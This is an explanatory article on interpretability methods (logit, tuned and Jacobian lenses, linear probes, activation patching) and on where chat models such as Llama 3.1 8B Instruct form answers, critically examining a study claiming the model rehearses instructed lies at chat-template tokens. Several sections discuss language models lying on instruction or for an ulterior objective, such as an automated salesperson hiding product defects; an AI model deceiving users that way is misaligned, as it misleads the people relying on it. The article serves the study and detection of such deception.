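# Where instruction-tuned language models form their answers before producing output

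## Chat templates and how a prompt passes through the model

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through instruction tuning, which means training it further on example conversations until it replies to requests. The model still receives each conversation as one continuous text. Software inserts fixed formatting symbols to mark where each speaker starts and stops, and several of these symbols fall between the end of the user's question and the first word of the reply.

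When a user asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2024, to name the capital of Australia, the model processes five formatting symbols after the question mark before it can produce a word. These symbols are the same for every question. The network has already processed the whole question by then, so "Canberra" could already be present in its internal states at these symbols, or it could form only at the last one. If the user asks for a false answer, the network might also represent Canberra first and then replace it with Sydney. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found false cities in the model's internal states at these symbols and concluded that the model constructs its lies there. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on the network's design, which limits what a formatting symbol can contribute to a reply.

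### The last tokens of a prompt

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization", and gives three to four characters as the average length of an English token. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens. A vocabulary also contains control tokens, which mark structure such as the end of a document or the start of a speaker's turn.

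A chat template is the set of rules that turns a list of messages into a single token sequence. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the company's page on prompt formats, shows how a user's question leads into the reply. For the question about Australia, the prompt ends like this:

| Place from the end | Token | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | question mark | last token of the user's message |
| 5 | end-of-turn marker (eot_id) | closes the user's message |
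| 4 | start-of-header marker (start_header_id) | opens the label for the next speaker |
| 3 | the word "assistant" | names the next speaker |
| 2 | end-of-header marker (end_header_id) | closes the label |
| 1 | double newline | separates the label from the reply |

The five tokens after the question mark are the template tokens. Huan and colleagues use the name "dummy tokens". The double newline is also the last prompt position, the place from which the network predicts the first word of the reply. This matters for reading their experiments: when they disable parts of the network "at dummy tokens", they do so at the four tokens from the end-of-turn marker to the end-of-header marker, and they treat the double newline separately. (Their appendix at one point labels the last position as a start-of-header marker. It also counts the question mark as sixth from the end, which leaves the double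 newline in last place.)

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the other model in their study, has a slightly different ending, also five tokens long: a marker that closes the user's message, a newline, a marker that opens the new turn, the word "assistant", and a second newline. The newer Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which a block of written reasoning comes between the header and the answer, so the last prompt position no longer predicts an answer word.

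Template tokens help to signal that a reply is due, apart from any information they may hold about the answer. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* warns that without the assistant header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) retrain chat models on raw text in a new language, then copy the special tokens' weights back from the original model. They hypothesize that these tokens help to activate instruction-following. Damaging a template token may therefore disturb the signal to reply, so a change in the reply does not by itself show that the token held the answer.

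### Layers, attention and MLP blocks

Inside the network, each token starts as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes two contributions and adds them to what is already there. In the notation that Huan and colleagues share with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the update is

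h_i(l) = h_i(l-1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here h_i(l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a_i(l) is what that layer's attention block adds, and m_i(l) is what its MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) adds. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Since every layer adds to the same sum, what layer 5 adds stays available to layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

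The attention block moves information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 32 heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's vector. The MLP block takes the resulting vector, which includes the attention output of the same layer, and transforms it without using any other token. The word "Australia" can therefore affect what happens at the double newline only through attention.

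Meng and colleagues measured these separate roles of MLP blocks and attention in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of a factual statement, so that the model tended to get the fact wrong, and then restored selected internal values from a run without noise. Across 1,000 statements, restoring MLP contributions at the last token of the subject's name raised the average probability of the correct word by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with up to 1.6 points for attention contributions at the same token. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They propose that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and attention in higher layers then copies the result to the position where it is used. If so, the model would gather facts about Australia at the "Australia"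 token, and attention would copy them from there to later tokens.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The network can make such a prediction at every position. At the start-of-header marker, for example, it would predict the word "assistant", but the software has already supplied that word and ignores the prediction. To generate the reply, the software uses only the prediction at the last prompt position. It picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next token.

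### What a later token can draw on

Models of this type apply a causal mask, which blocks attention from any token to the tokens after it. Meng and colleagues write the attention contribution as

a_i(l) = attn(h_1(l-1), h_2(l-1), ..., h_i(l-1))

The list in the formula stops at token i, so information cannot pass from later tokens to earlier ones. Every entry has the index l-1, so when a later token attends to earlier ones in layer l, it can use only their states as they entered that layer.

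Suppose that "Sydney" first appears at the start-of-header marker in layer 25. The double newline can draw on it only from layer 26 onward. If the double newline already favours Sydney after layer 20, the word's appearance at the marker in layer 25 cannot be the cause, but less recognisable information at the marker in layer 12 still could be. Any claim that an answer forms at a template token and then moves to the last prompt position has to be consistent with this timing.

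Layer 32 is the last layer, so no later layer can carry what it writes at a template token to other tokens. The output there can change from a city name to the word "assistant" without affecting the reply.

The mask also limits how useful the extra tokens are as working space. Five template tokens give the network five more positions at which to compute in parallel. They do not lengthen the longest possible chain of steps, because information passed from one token to another still has to go through the same 32 layers before the first word comes out. Written reasoning does lengthen the chain, because each word the model produces becomes new input that goes through all the layers again.

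Word order matters for the same reason. In the prompt that Huan and colleagues print, the instruction to lie comes before the question, so the network's states at the word "Australia" can depend on it. If the instruction came at the end, those states would be identical in the honest and lying versions, and any difference would have to arise later.

### What training asks of the template tokens

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates instruction tuning with a similar question. Asked for the capital of France, a base model (one without this extra training) might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. A tuned model replies that it is Paris. The method of training is the same as before, in that the developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. What usually changes is which tokens count. Lambert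 describes the standard practice of prompt masking, under which the developer leaves the prompt out of the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce). The loss then becomes an average over the set R of reply tokens:

loss = -(1/|R|) × sum over t in R of log p(x_t | all tokens before t)

According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, developers usually mask the assistant header when the application inserts it, but usually keep the token that ends the reply because the model has to learn when to stop. Masking the prompt is common but not universal. According to *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used training library, the library masks the prompt by default when the data is already divided into prompts and completions. For ordinary conversation data, the developer has to turn on the option that restricts the loss to the assistant's messages.

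It is unclear whether Llama 3.1 was trained to predict the assistant header. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the model family, states that the supervised stage masks the loss on prompt tokens, but does not specify whether the header belongs to the prompt. A later stage, direct preference optimization, trains the model to favour the better of two responses. In that stage, the developers masked header and termination tokens in both responses, after finding that these tokens could lead to repetitive endings or abrupt stops. They suspected that training was pushing the model to make the same token both more and less likely, because it appeared in both responses. The masking suggests that their data counted headers as part of a response, so the supervised stage may have trained the model to predict them.

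Training still affects how the model processes tokens whose loss is masked. Raschka points out that these tokens remain in the input, that the reply can attend to them, and that the reply's loss still changes the computations that produce their internal states. The double newline has a more direct role because the model predicts the reply's first word from it, and that word counts towards the loss. Training can therefore shape a template token's state to suit the coming reply even when the loss excludes that token's own next-token prediction. Traces of an answer at these tokens would not be surprising, but they would be little evidence that the reply depends on them.

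### Three meanings of "the answer is formed"

An answer is decodable at a given token and layer if an observer can recover it from the network's internal state there. The result depends on the method used to read the state as well as on the network. A classifier trained to recover the answer may rely on a pattern that no later layer uses.

To show that the network uses an answer, an experimenter has to remove or change the state in question and see whether the reply changes. A decodable answer may go unused. For example, a city name that appears in layer 32 at the start-of-header marker is decodable, but by the rule on attention it cannot affect the reply. The reply could also depend on a template token even if no city name ranks high in its state, because the token might pass on something like "a city in Australia, but a false one".

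The strongest meaning is that the answer is settled and can no longer change. For a fixed prompt, the network's calculation is deterministic, so the prompt trivially settles the probabilities for the first word before layer 1 has run, though the word itself may vary if the software draws it at random from those probabilities. The claim is more informative if it specifies an intervention that no longer affects the answer. For example, blocking all attention from the double newline to earlier tokens after layer 20 might leave the first word unchanged. Finding that the same word stays in first place in every remaining layer would be weaker evidence, because those layers might have changed it under a different intervention.

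### Instructed lies and honest mistakes

"Sydney" is a common wrong answer to the question about Australia, but the answer alone isn't enough to tell why a model gave it. An honest mistake is a false answer to a plain request, from a model that lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it. An instructed lie is a false answer that a model gives when instructed to, though it answers the same question correctly when asked to be honest. This definition doesn't depend on intentions, and an experimenter can check it by asking each question both ways.

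Huan and colleagues use probabilities to distinguish lying from hallucination, their word for honest mistakes. They add up the probability the model gives to all correct answers, P(truth), and average it over a set of questions. Under a plain request, 1 - P(truth) is the rate of hallucination. When the prompt gives the model a reason to lie, the same quantity is the rate of lying. One experiment uses only questions on which the model errs with a probability below 0.1 when asked plainly and above 0.9 when told to answer falsely, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the false answers. A weakness of the measure is that it also counts refusals and gibberish as failures to tell the truth. Unaltered models rarely produce either in reply to simple questions, but models with disabled parts do, so the researchers use a graded score for those models.

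An instructed lie is also a weak example of lying, because the person who asks for it knows the answer will be false and isn't deceived. Huan and colleagues are ultimately interested in models that state falsehoods for an "ulterior objective", such as an automated salesperson that hides a product's defects. Attention can collect the instruction from the tokens of "tell a lie", but if a prompt only sets a sales target, the network would have to produce the falsehood in some other way.

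## How predictions are read at each layer and how they usually develop

To follow "Canberra" or "Sydney" through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher needs a way to turn the vector at each token into words. Huan and colleagues used the simplest tool, the logit lens. Other researchers have built lenses that need training, as well as classifiers that detect a single property such as truth. These methods can give different results for the same vector, so any claim about what a layer contains depends partly on which method the researcher used.

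### The logit lens

A network applies its output step only once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer. If h_l is the vector for one token after layer l, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the formula is

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The first operation, norm, applies the network's final normalisation to the vector, so that its size matches what the unembedding matrix normally receives. The multiplication and the softmax then work as they do at the end of the network. The scores that go into the softmax are called logits, which gives the lens its name. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so a token with a logit one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one with a logit three points higher is about 20 times as probable.

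The last layer's vector is the sum of h_l and everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting those later additions to zero. Its output is the prediction the network would make without them, which the network never calculates itself.

The blogger nostalgebraist first described the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right grammatical type, and the readout then came close to the final prediction, often well before the last layer. Many of the early predictions were wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, some layers favoured "million", although the network eventually predicted a comma.

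The lens would return gibberish if a network rotated its vectors at every layer, which a network could do without losing information or changing its output. nostalgebraist suggests that GPT-2 doesn't do this because each layer adds to the same running sum, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

The lens scores candidates for the next token, so a city name at the top of the readout is easy to interpret at the double newline. At the four template tokens before it, a city name would be a wrong prediction, and the next template token normally replaces it in the last layers.

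### Rank, probability and entropy

Researchers usually display the results as a grid of layers and tokens. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, each cell typically shows the most probable token and one number, which may be that token's probability, its rank or the entropy of the whole distribution.

Whether a reader tracks rank, probability or raw score affects what they notice. A word can climb from 50,000th place to tenth while its probability stays close to zero. Raw scores can rise for every token at once without changing the probabilities. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found this in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, at a layer near the end of the chat model OLMo 7B Instruct.

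Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = -(sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log p(v))

Entropy is measured in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms and in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. An entropy of 6 bits corresponds to 64 equally likely words (2 to the power of 6), and 6 nats to about 403 (e to the power of 6). If a paper reports an entropy of 6 without the unit, the equivalent number of words is therefore uncertain by a factor of about six. The maximum entropy for a vocabulary the size of Qwen's is about 17.2 bits, or 11.9 nats. An even split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

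Entropy doesn't show which words are most likely or whether there is a clear favourite. If "Sydney" has a probability of one half and 1,024 other words share the rest equally, the entropy is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely words, even though "Sydney" is a clear favourite. Entropy can also fall because a layer gives a punctuation mark high probability.

### Lenses that need training

The logit lens works badly on some models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token. They also averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared each layer's averages with those of the last layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo, the gap was 4 to 5 bits (by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match). By the same measure, the final outputs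 of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. So if a word's probability rises steadily through the layers, part of the rise may come from the lens.

Their remedy is the tuned lens, which first corrects the vector:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Each layer has its own matrix A_l and vector b_l. Training adjusts only these, not the language model, to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final prediction. A lens trained on a base model can also work on a chat model. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA. When they tested both lenses on Vicuna with a set of assistant conversations, the two did about equally well.

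A learned lens can be much more accurate than the logit lens in the middle layers. In an experiment in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned lens reached a decoding accuracy of 30 to 36 percent there, compared with about 5 to 8 percent for the logit lens. It also made the steps towards one completion visible six layers earlier.

However, a lens that shows the answer at an earlier layer is not necessarily more accurate. A tuned lens is trained to predict the final output from any information in the vector. Suppose a middle layer has combined "Australia" with "capital" but hasn't yet retrieved the city. The lens might still rank "Canberra" first, because that combination usually leads to it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, makes the general objection that the lens can report associations that only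 later layers would compute.

The review prefers a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at Anthropic. They calculate how a tiny change to the vector at layer l would alter the last layer's vectors, both at the same token and at later tokens. The average over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J_l for each layer, and the readout is

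lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

Because the average includes later tokens, the Jacobian lens can pick up words that the model may produce several tokens later. That makes it a more natural fit for template tokens than the logit lens. According to the review, versions that cover only the next token score just slightly better than the logit lens.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives little of use in roughly the first third of the layers. Its readout then shows concepts related to the task through a long middle stretch, and switches to the next token in the last few layers. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model count to five, the middle-layer readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. But in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, the Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested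 in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

Any fitted lens also depends on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text. At one layer, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top words for every prompt, whereas refitting in the same language changed the top word for at most 10 percent of prompts. The difference was partly superficial, since the same underlying feature contributed most to both top words for up to 78 percent of prompts, but the exact word still depends on the fitting text as well as the network.

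### Linear probes

Lenses describe a vector in words from the vocabulary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property of the researcher's choosing. To build a truth probe, the researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false, saves the vectors from one layer, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · h_l + b)))

Probes can detect properties that no single token expresses, such as whether the instructions call for a false answer. But they need labelled examples and can learn shortcuts. If the true statements in the training set are shorter, a probe may do well by tracking length. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) takes two common precautions against this kind of error. It keeps each question and its reversed version in the same set when splitting training from test data, and it repeats the training with shuffled labels to measure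 how well a probe can do by chance.

That paper, which studies whether a model can tell which of two events causes the other, also compares the probe with the model's own Yes or No output from the same run. It finds that the internal state can encode the causal direction even when the answer doesn't express it. A lens that only ranked "Yes" and "No" could miss that information.

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens on the model's own predictions, so training does not reward it for learning more than the model has learned. Training a probe on outside labels does reward this, so the probe may draw distinctions that the model never makes.

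### Common words come first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used tuned lenses to trace predictions through four base models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer, compared with 33 percent after the last. About 80 percent of these early predictions changed before the last layer. Early predictions from outside the thousand most frequent tokens almost never remained the top prediction.

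The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They think the early layers have too little context to do better than corpus statistics, and that later layers replace the guesses with words that fit the context. Grammatical words become the top prediction earlier than content words. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first ranked top around layer 5 of 32 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

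"Guess" may be too strong a word for what happens in the first layers, where the interpretation is less certain than the revision in later layers. A lens trained to match the final output will favour common words whenever a vector contains little information about the next token, because that is the safest prediction. The readout would look the same whether the network had promoted "the" or had done nothing yet. Gupta and colleagues checked for a related bias by cutting the influence of "the" on the lens's training by a factor of 1,000. It was still the second most frequent top word in the early layers, and they conclude that the vectors really do contain this information. With the logit lens, most top words in the same layers are rare, which they attribute to that lens's failure to decode early vectors.

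### The options rise before the choice

When a task allows only a few answers, the valid options tend to reach the top of the readout before the model selects one. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a True/False question and tested it on four other tasks: multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, sentiment classification, inference between sentences, and paraphrase detection. Each prompt contained four solved examples. The options usually reached the top in the first half of the network, and their order changed in the second half.

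The top-ranked word during that second phase may just be a default. On sentiment questions, Pythia 6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, and on MMLU the middle layers tended to favour answer A. If "Sydney" ranked first in a middle layer under an instruction to lie, a researcher would need to know how often it ranks first there anyway.

To test the two phases without a lens, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on a different prompt. They took the vector at the last position of a sentiment question and put it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. When they did this in an early layer, Pythia 6.9B still chose a letter from A to D, but in a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". By that depth, the vector determined the set of options, and the remaining layers did not restore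 the right one.

For three of the four models, the tuned lens located this change at about the same layer as patching did. In Llama 3 8B, the full set of valid options reached the top later than the patching results would suggest, because the readouts also included "neutral", which wasn't an allowed answer, and sometimes a lowercase version of a letter. This is a reason for caution in the study of Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, since the layer where a list of candidates looks complete may not be the layer where the network's behaviour changes.

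Wiegreffe and colleagues had earlier distinguished the layers that causally affect a chat model's answer from those where the answer is readable. They used two versions of each multiple-choice question, with the correct answer under different letters, and patched the vector at the last prompt token between them. In OLMo 7B Instruct, a patch at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, but the logit lens showed the largest increases for the chosen letter only at layers 26 and 29. The information that determined the answer was therefore present a couple of layers before it became readable with the lens. Within layer 24, attention accounted for most of the effect, which the researchers traced to a single head.

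They then replaced the usual labels with Q, Z, R and X. OLMo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, though the prompt didn't use them as labels, then switched abruptly to the new labels at layer 29. Qwen2.5 1.5B did the same, switching at layer 23. When the labels were 1 to 4, however, OLMo's probabilities for A to D stayed negligible. A network can therefore favour a familiar answer at first and later replace it without any deception, so such a switch alone is weak evidence of a lie.

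An older experiment comes closer to the contrast between true and false answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models classification examples with either correct or systematically swapped labels, then a new item to classify. The logit lens gave similar accuracy in both cases up to a certain depth, after which the accuracies diverged. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for nearly all of the datasets. With swapped labels, GPT-J classified 37.4 percent of items correctly, but 47.7 percent when the researchers switched off every layer after the sixteenth. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers raised accuracy almost as much, to 47.6 percent, while switching off only the MLP blocks raised it to 38.0 percent. The late attention heads appeared to copy the false labels from the examples.

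The corresponding gain was 2.7 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, each with a standard error of about 1.5. The general pattern also appeared in three instruction-tuned models. But these models were imitating examples, not following an instruction to lie, so the layers where the curves diverged may not be the layers where an explicit instruction takes effect.

### The first token of a fact needs the most layers

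Models need more layers to recall a fact than to produce a function word. Gupta and colleagues gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and recorded the first layer at which each token of a correct answer reached a given rank. One-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. When the answer had several tokens, the first token didn't reach the top rank until about layer 25 in both models.

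Later tokens emerged at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. After "New York", the word "City" requires little further computation, because the model has already selected the place and the earlier words are now part of its input. This is one reason experiments on the origin of an answer concentrate on the last prompt position, where the model predicts the first word.

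These figures cover only correct answers. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the analysis for wrong answers, using another language model, Gemini 2.5, to judge where each false fact ends. The first token again tended to need more layers than the tokens after it, but the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. The researchers suggest that a false fact may be easier to retrieve. A comparison between honest answers and lies could therefore mislead if the true city takes two tokens and the false one takes only one, because any difference in depth might come from the number of tokens.

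### Readable answers, used answers and hidden ones

Lenses and probes cannot show whether the network uses the information they detect. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational rather than causal".

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truth probe reads with the features that affect the model's answer. They instructed Gemma 2 9B Instruct to give the wrong answer, True or False, to factual statements, and used an existing truth probe at the last token of the prompt. They identified features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a vector into many features, few of which are active at once. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's preference for True over False. Only 12 features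 were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing an equally small set that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The gap narrowed to 12.2 percent against 8.5 when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The experiment is also a limited test of lying, because the model still answered correctly 40 percent of the time when told not to. Removing the shared features did not restore honesty either, so a feature that affects the answer does not necessarily control whether the model lies. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 changed from False to True, regardless of which was correct.

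Not finding a word in a readout proves equally little, because the network may still hold the information. When GPT-2 had to repeat the unusual word "plasma" from earlier in a sentence, nostalgebraist found that the word stayed far down the ranking until the very last layers, although the network must have kept enough information to copy it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt tells the model to think of a sport without naming it. At one middle layer, the Jacobian lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens, applied to the same vector, shows punctuation fragments at about 0.001. So even if the logit lens didn't show "Canberra" at a template token, the information could still be there.

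Models also differ in how much they use the information that can be read from their layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies directions that encode which broader category a word belongs to. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions scored relatively well both at recovering the category and at influencing the model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often recovered the category reasonably well but had little influence on the predictions.

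*Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods for altering a model's behaviour carry over to other models, using up to 36 models from 14 families. One of the methods, DoLa, favours words whose probability has grown between an early layer and the last, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 percent and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23 to 26 percent. Accuracy did not improve for any of the other eight models, and for Qwen2 72B it fell from 44 to 39 percent.

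In the models plotted with the logit lens, including Llama 3 8B, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low for most of the network and then began to rise at the same layer. A false answer that becomes readable late may therefore be developing at the same layers as a true one would.

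## Candidate answers at the template tokens

Huan and colleagues base their account of how a lie forms on a grid of logit-lens readings from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The prompt asks for a one-word answer, tells the model to "tell a lie or deceive the user", and then asks for the capital of Australia. Each cell shows the top word at one token after one layer, and its colour shows the entropy. The researchers call the appearance of wrong cities at the template tokens "rehearsal".

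### From Canberra to Melbourne

Their appendix describes the readings at three tokens:

| Token | Top words in late layers | Entropy | Top word after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | Canberra | about 2 | end-of-turn marker |
| Start-of-header marker | New York, Sydney, Perth | about 6 | "assistant" |
| Double newline (last prompt position) | not described | not given | Melbourne |

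The true answer, "Canberra", ranks first at the question mark even though the instruction to lie comes earlier in the prompt. The model can attend to that instruction at the question mark, so lack of access to it can't explain the ranking. The network may retrieve the fact first and apply the instruction later.

Another possibility is that the instruction to lie doesn't apply to what the network is predicting at the question mark. The instruction is addressed to the assistant, but the question mark is still part of the user's message, so any text directly after it would be the user's. The network may favour "Canberra" there just because questions in ordinary text are often followed by their correct answers. If so, the change to false cities at the template tokens would partly reflect the change of speaker.

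The correct answer also appears at the question mark in another prompt. In *MicroLens*, a paper on a tool for viewing and editing internal states, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Google's chat model Gemma 3 4B for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. The logit lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34. The answer was readable there even though the user's message continued with a request to think step by step.

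Huan and colleagues describe the reading at the question mark as confident and the one at the start-of-header marker as hesitant. The entropies allow a rough check. Entropy is the average of log(1/p) over the distribution, and log(1/p) is smallest for the top word, so that word's probability must be at least 2^(-H) if the entropy H is in bits, or e^(-H) if it is in nats. The paper doesn't give the unit. At an entropy of 2, "Canberra" has a probability of at least 25 percent if the unit is bits, or 14 percent if it is nats. At an entropy of 6, the minimum for the leading city is only 1.6 percent or 0.25 percent, respectively. The false cities may have been only slightly more probable than many other words.

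"New York" is an odd candidate for the capital of Australia, which suggests that part of the readout reflects a general expectation of some well-known city. Because a lens scores single tokens, the cell probably shows only "New" or "York". If it shows "New", that could just as well be the start of "New South Wales".

The appendix lists three places at the start-of-header marker, and none of them is the final answer, "Melbourne". The main text includes "Melbourne" among the candidates at the template tokens but doesn't give a token or a layer for it. The readings at the start-of-header marker fit a weaker description than "rehearsal", which suggests that the network practises the answer it will give. In the weaker description, the network represents that the answer should be a city, and probably a wrong one.

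### The last-layer switch

At the question mark and the start-of-header marker, the city names rank first until the last layer. The model must drop them there to predict the next token correctly, because "assistant" follows the start-of-header marker whether the reply will be Canberra or Melbourne. The model predicts "assistant" correctly, which mildly suggests that its training covered the header, though Meta's technical report is unclear on this.

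The switch doesn't require the last layer to erase the city. Suppose that after layer 31 the logit for "Sydney" is 12 and the logit for "assistant" is 9, which makes "Sydney" about 20 times as probable. If layer 32 adds 8 points to "assistant" and nothing to "Sydney", then "assistant" becomes about 150 times as probable. Everything in the vector that favoured "Sydney" is still there. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the final normalisation, which rescales all the scores.)

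Later tokens never receive the switched version, because attention in layer 32 uses the states from just before the switch. A city name that ranked first at the marker in layer 31 is therefore still available to the double newline.

City names that become available that late are of limited use, however, because ablations by Huan and colleagues suggest that the double newline draws on the template tokens mainly around layer 13. If the city names become readable at those tokens only in the late layers, the double newline must be drawing on something else at layer 13 that the logit lens doesn't show as a city.

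The switch also occurs in text without a chat template. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and examined its layers with the Jacobian lens. At the token "Dallas", "Texas" ranked first in most layers from 28 to 32, and then a comma did. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, calls the layers where this switch happens the "motor" regime.

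In the same grid, the top word at "containing", one token before "Dallas", was "Arizona" from layer 24 to layer 32. The model had not yet processed the name of any city, so it could not have determined which state the sentence was about. A plausible name can therefore be the top word for nine layers even when it is only a default guess of the right type. "Sydney" at the start-of-header marker is based on more information, because the model has already processed the question, but its presence alone doesn't show that the model has settled on a particular lie.

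### The honest run

When Huan and colleagues leave out the instruction to lie, the grid again shows an answer at several tokens before the reply, and the last layer again switches to the template. They state in the appendix that rehearsal "is not unique to lying", but the answers differ between the two runs. Their project page describes the honest run as predicting "Canberra" repeatedly, at various layers. In the lying run, "Canberra" appears at the earlier tokens and the false cities first appear at the template tokens.

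The conclusions drawn from this vary in strength. The main text says only that significant computation for the lie "could occur" at these tokens. The project page says the grid reveals a systematic pattern in which the model uses the template tokens to prepare its deceptive response, and the appendix concludes that the evidence "proved" that lies form in several stages before the last token. The main text's cautious claim is better supported. The two prompts lead to different answers, so any traces of the coming answer at the template tokens would also differ between them.

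A more informative comparison would keep the answer the same and vary only whether it is honest. An honest model asked for Australia's largest city should say Sydney, so "Sydney" might appear at the template tokens even when the model isn't lying. An even closer control would be to ask the model for an Australian city that isn't the capital. This allows nearly the same answers as the instruction to lie, but the reply is true. If the grid for this control looked like the lying grid, the readings would reflect the choice of a non-capital city rather than anything specific to lying.

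The entropies need the same control. The values of 2 and 6 both come from the lying run, but from different tokens, and the paper doesn't report the honest run's entropy at the start-of-header marker. One would also expect a wider spread when the model lies, because many false capitals are acceptable answers and only one capital is true.

Because each cell shows only the top word, the grid also doesn't show whether "Canberra" has disappeared from the template tokens or dropped to second place. In the first case, the network would have replaced the true answer by that point, while in the second it would still hold the true answer alongside the false ones.

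### One grid for each condition

The paper shows one grid for lying and one for honesty, both about Australia. Huan and colleagues report similar observations with other prompts and questions, but they don't say how many they examined or how many showed the pattern. They repeated the ablations on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but not the lens readings. No other group appears to have published a replication of the grids.

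A single example is weak evidence of how often the pattern occurs. Even if only 5 percent of prompts produced it, researchers could still find one to use as an illustration, and they rarely pick illustrations at random. There are also many places to look, since five template tokens and 32 layers make 160 cells, and a false city in any of them might count as a rehearsal.

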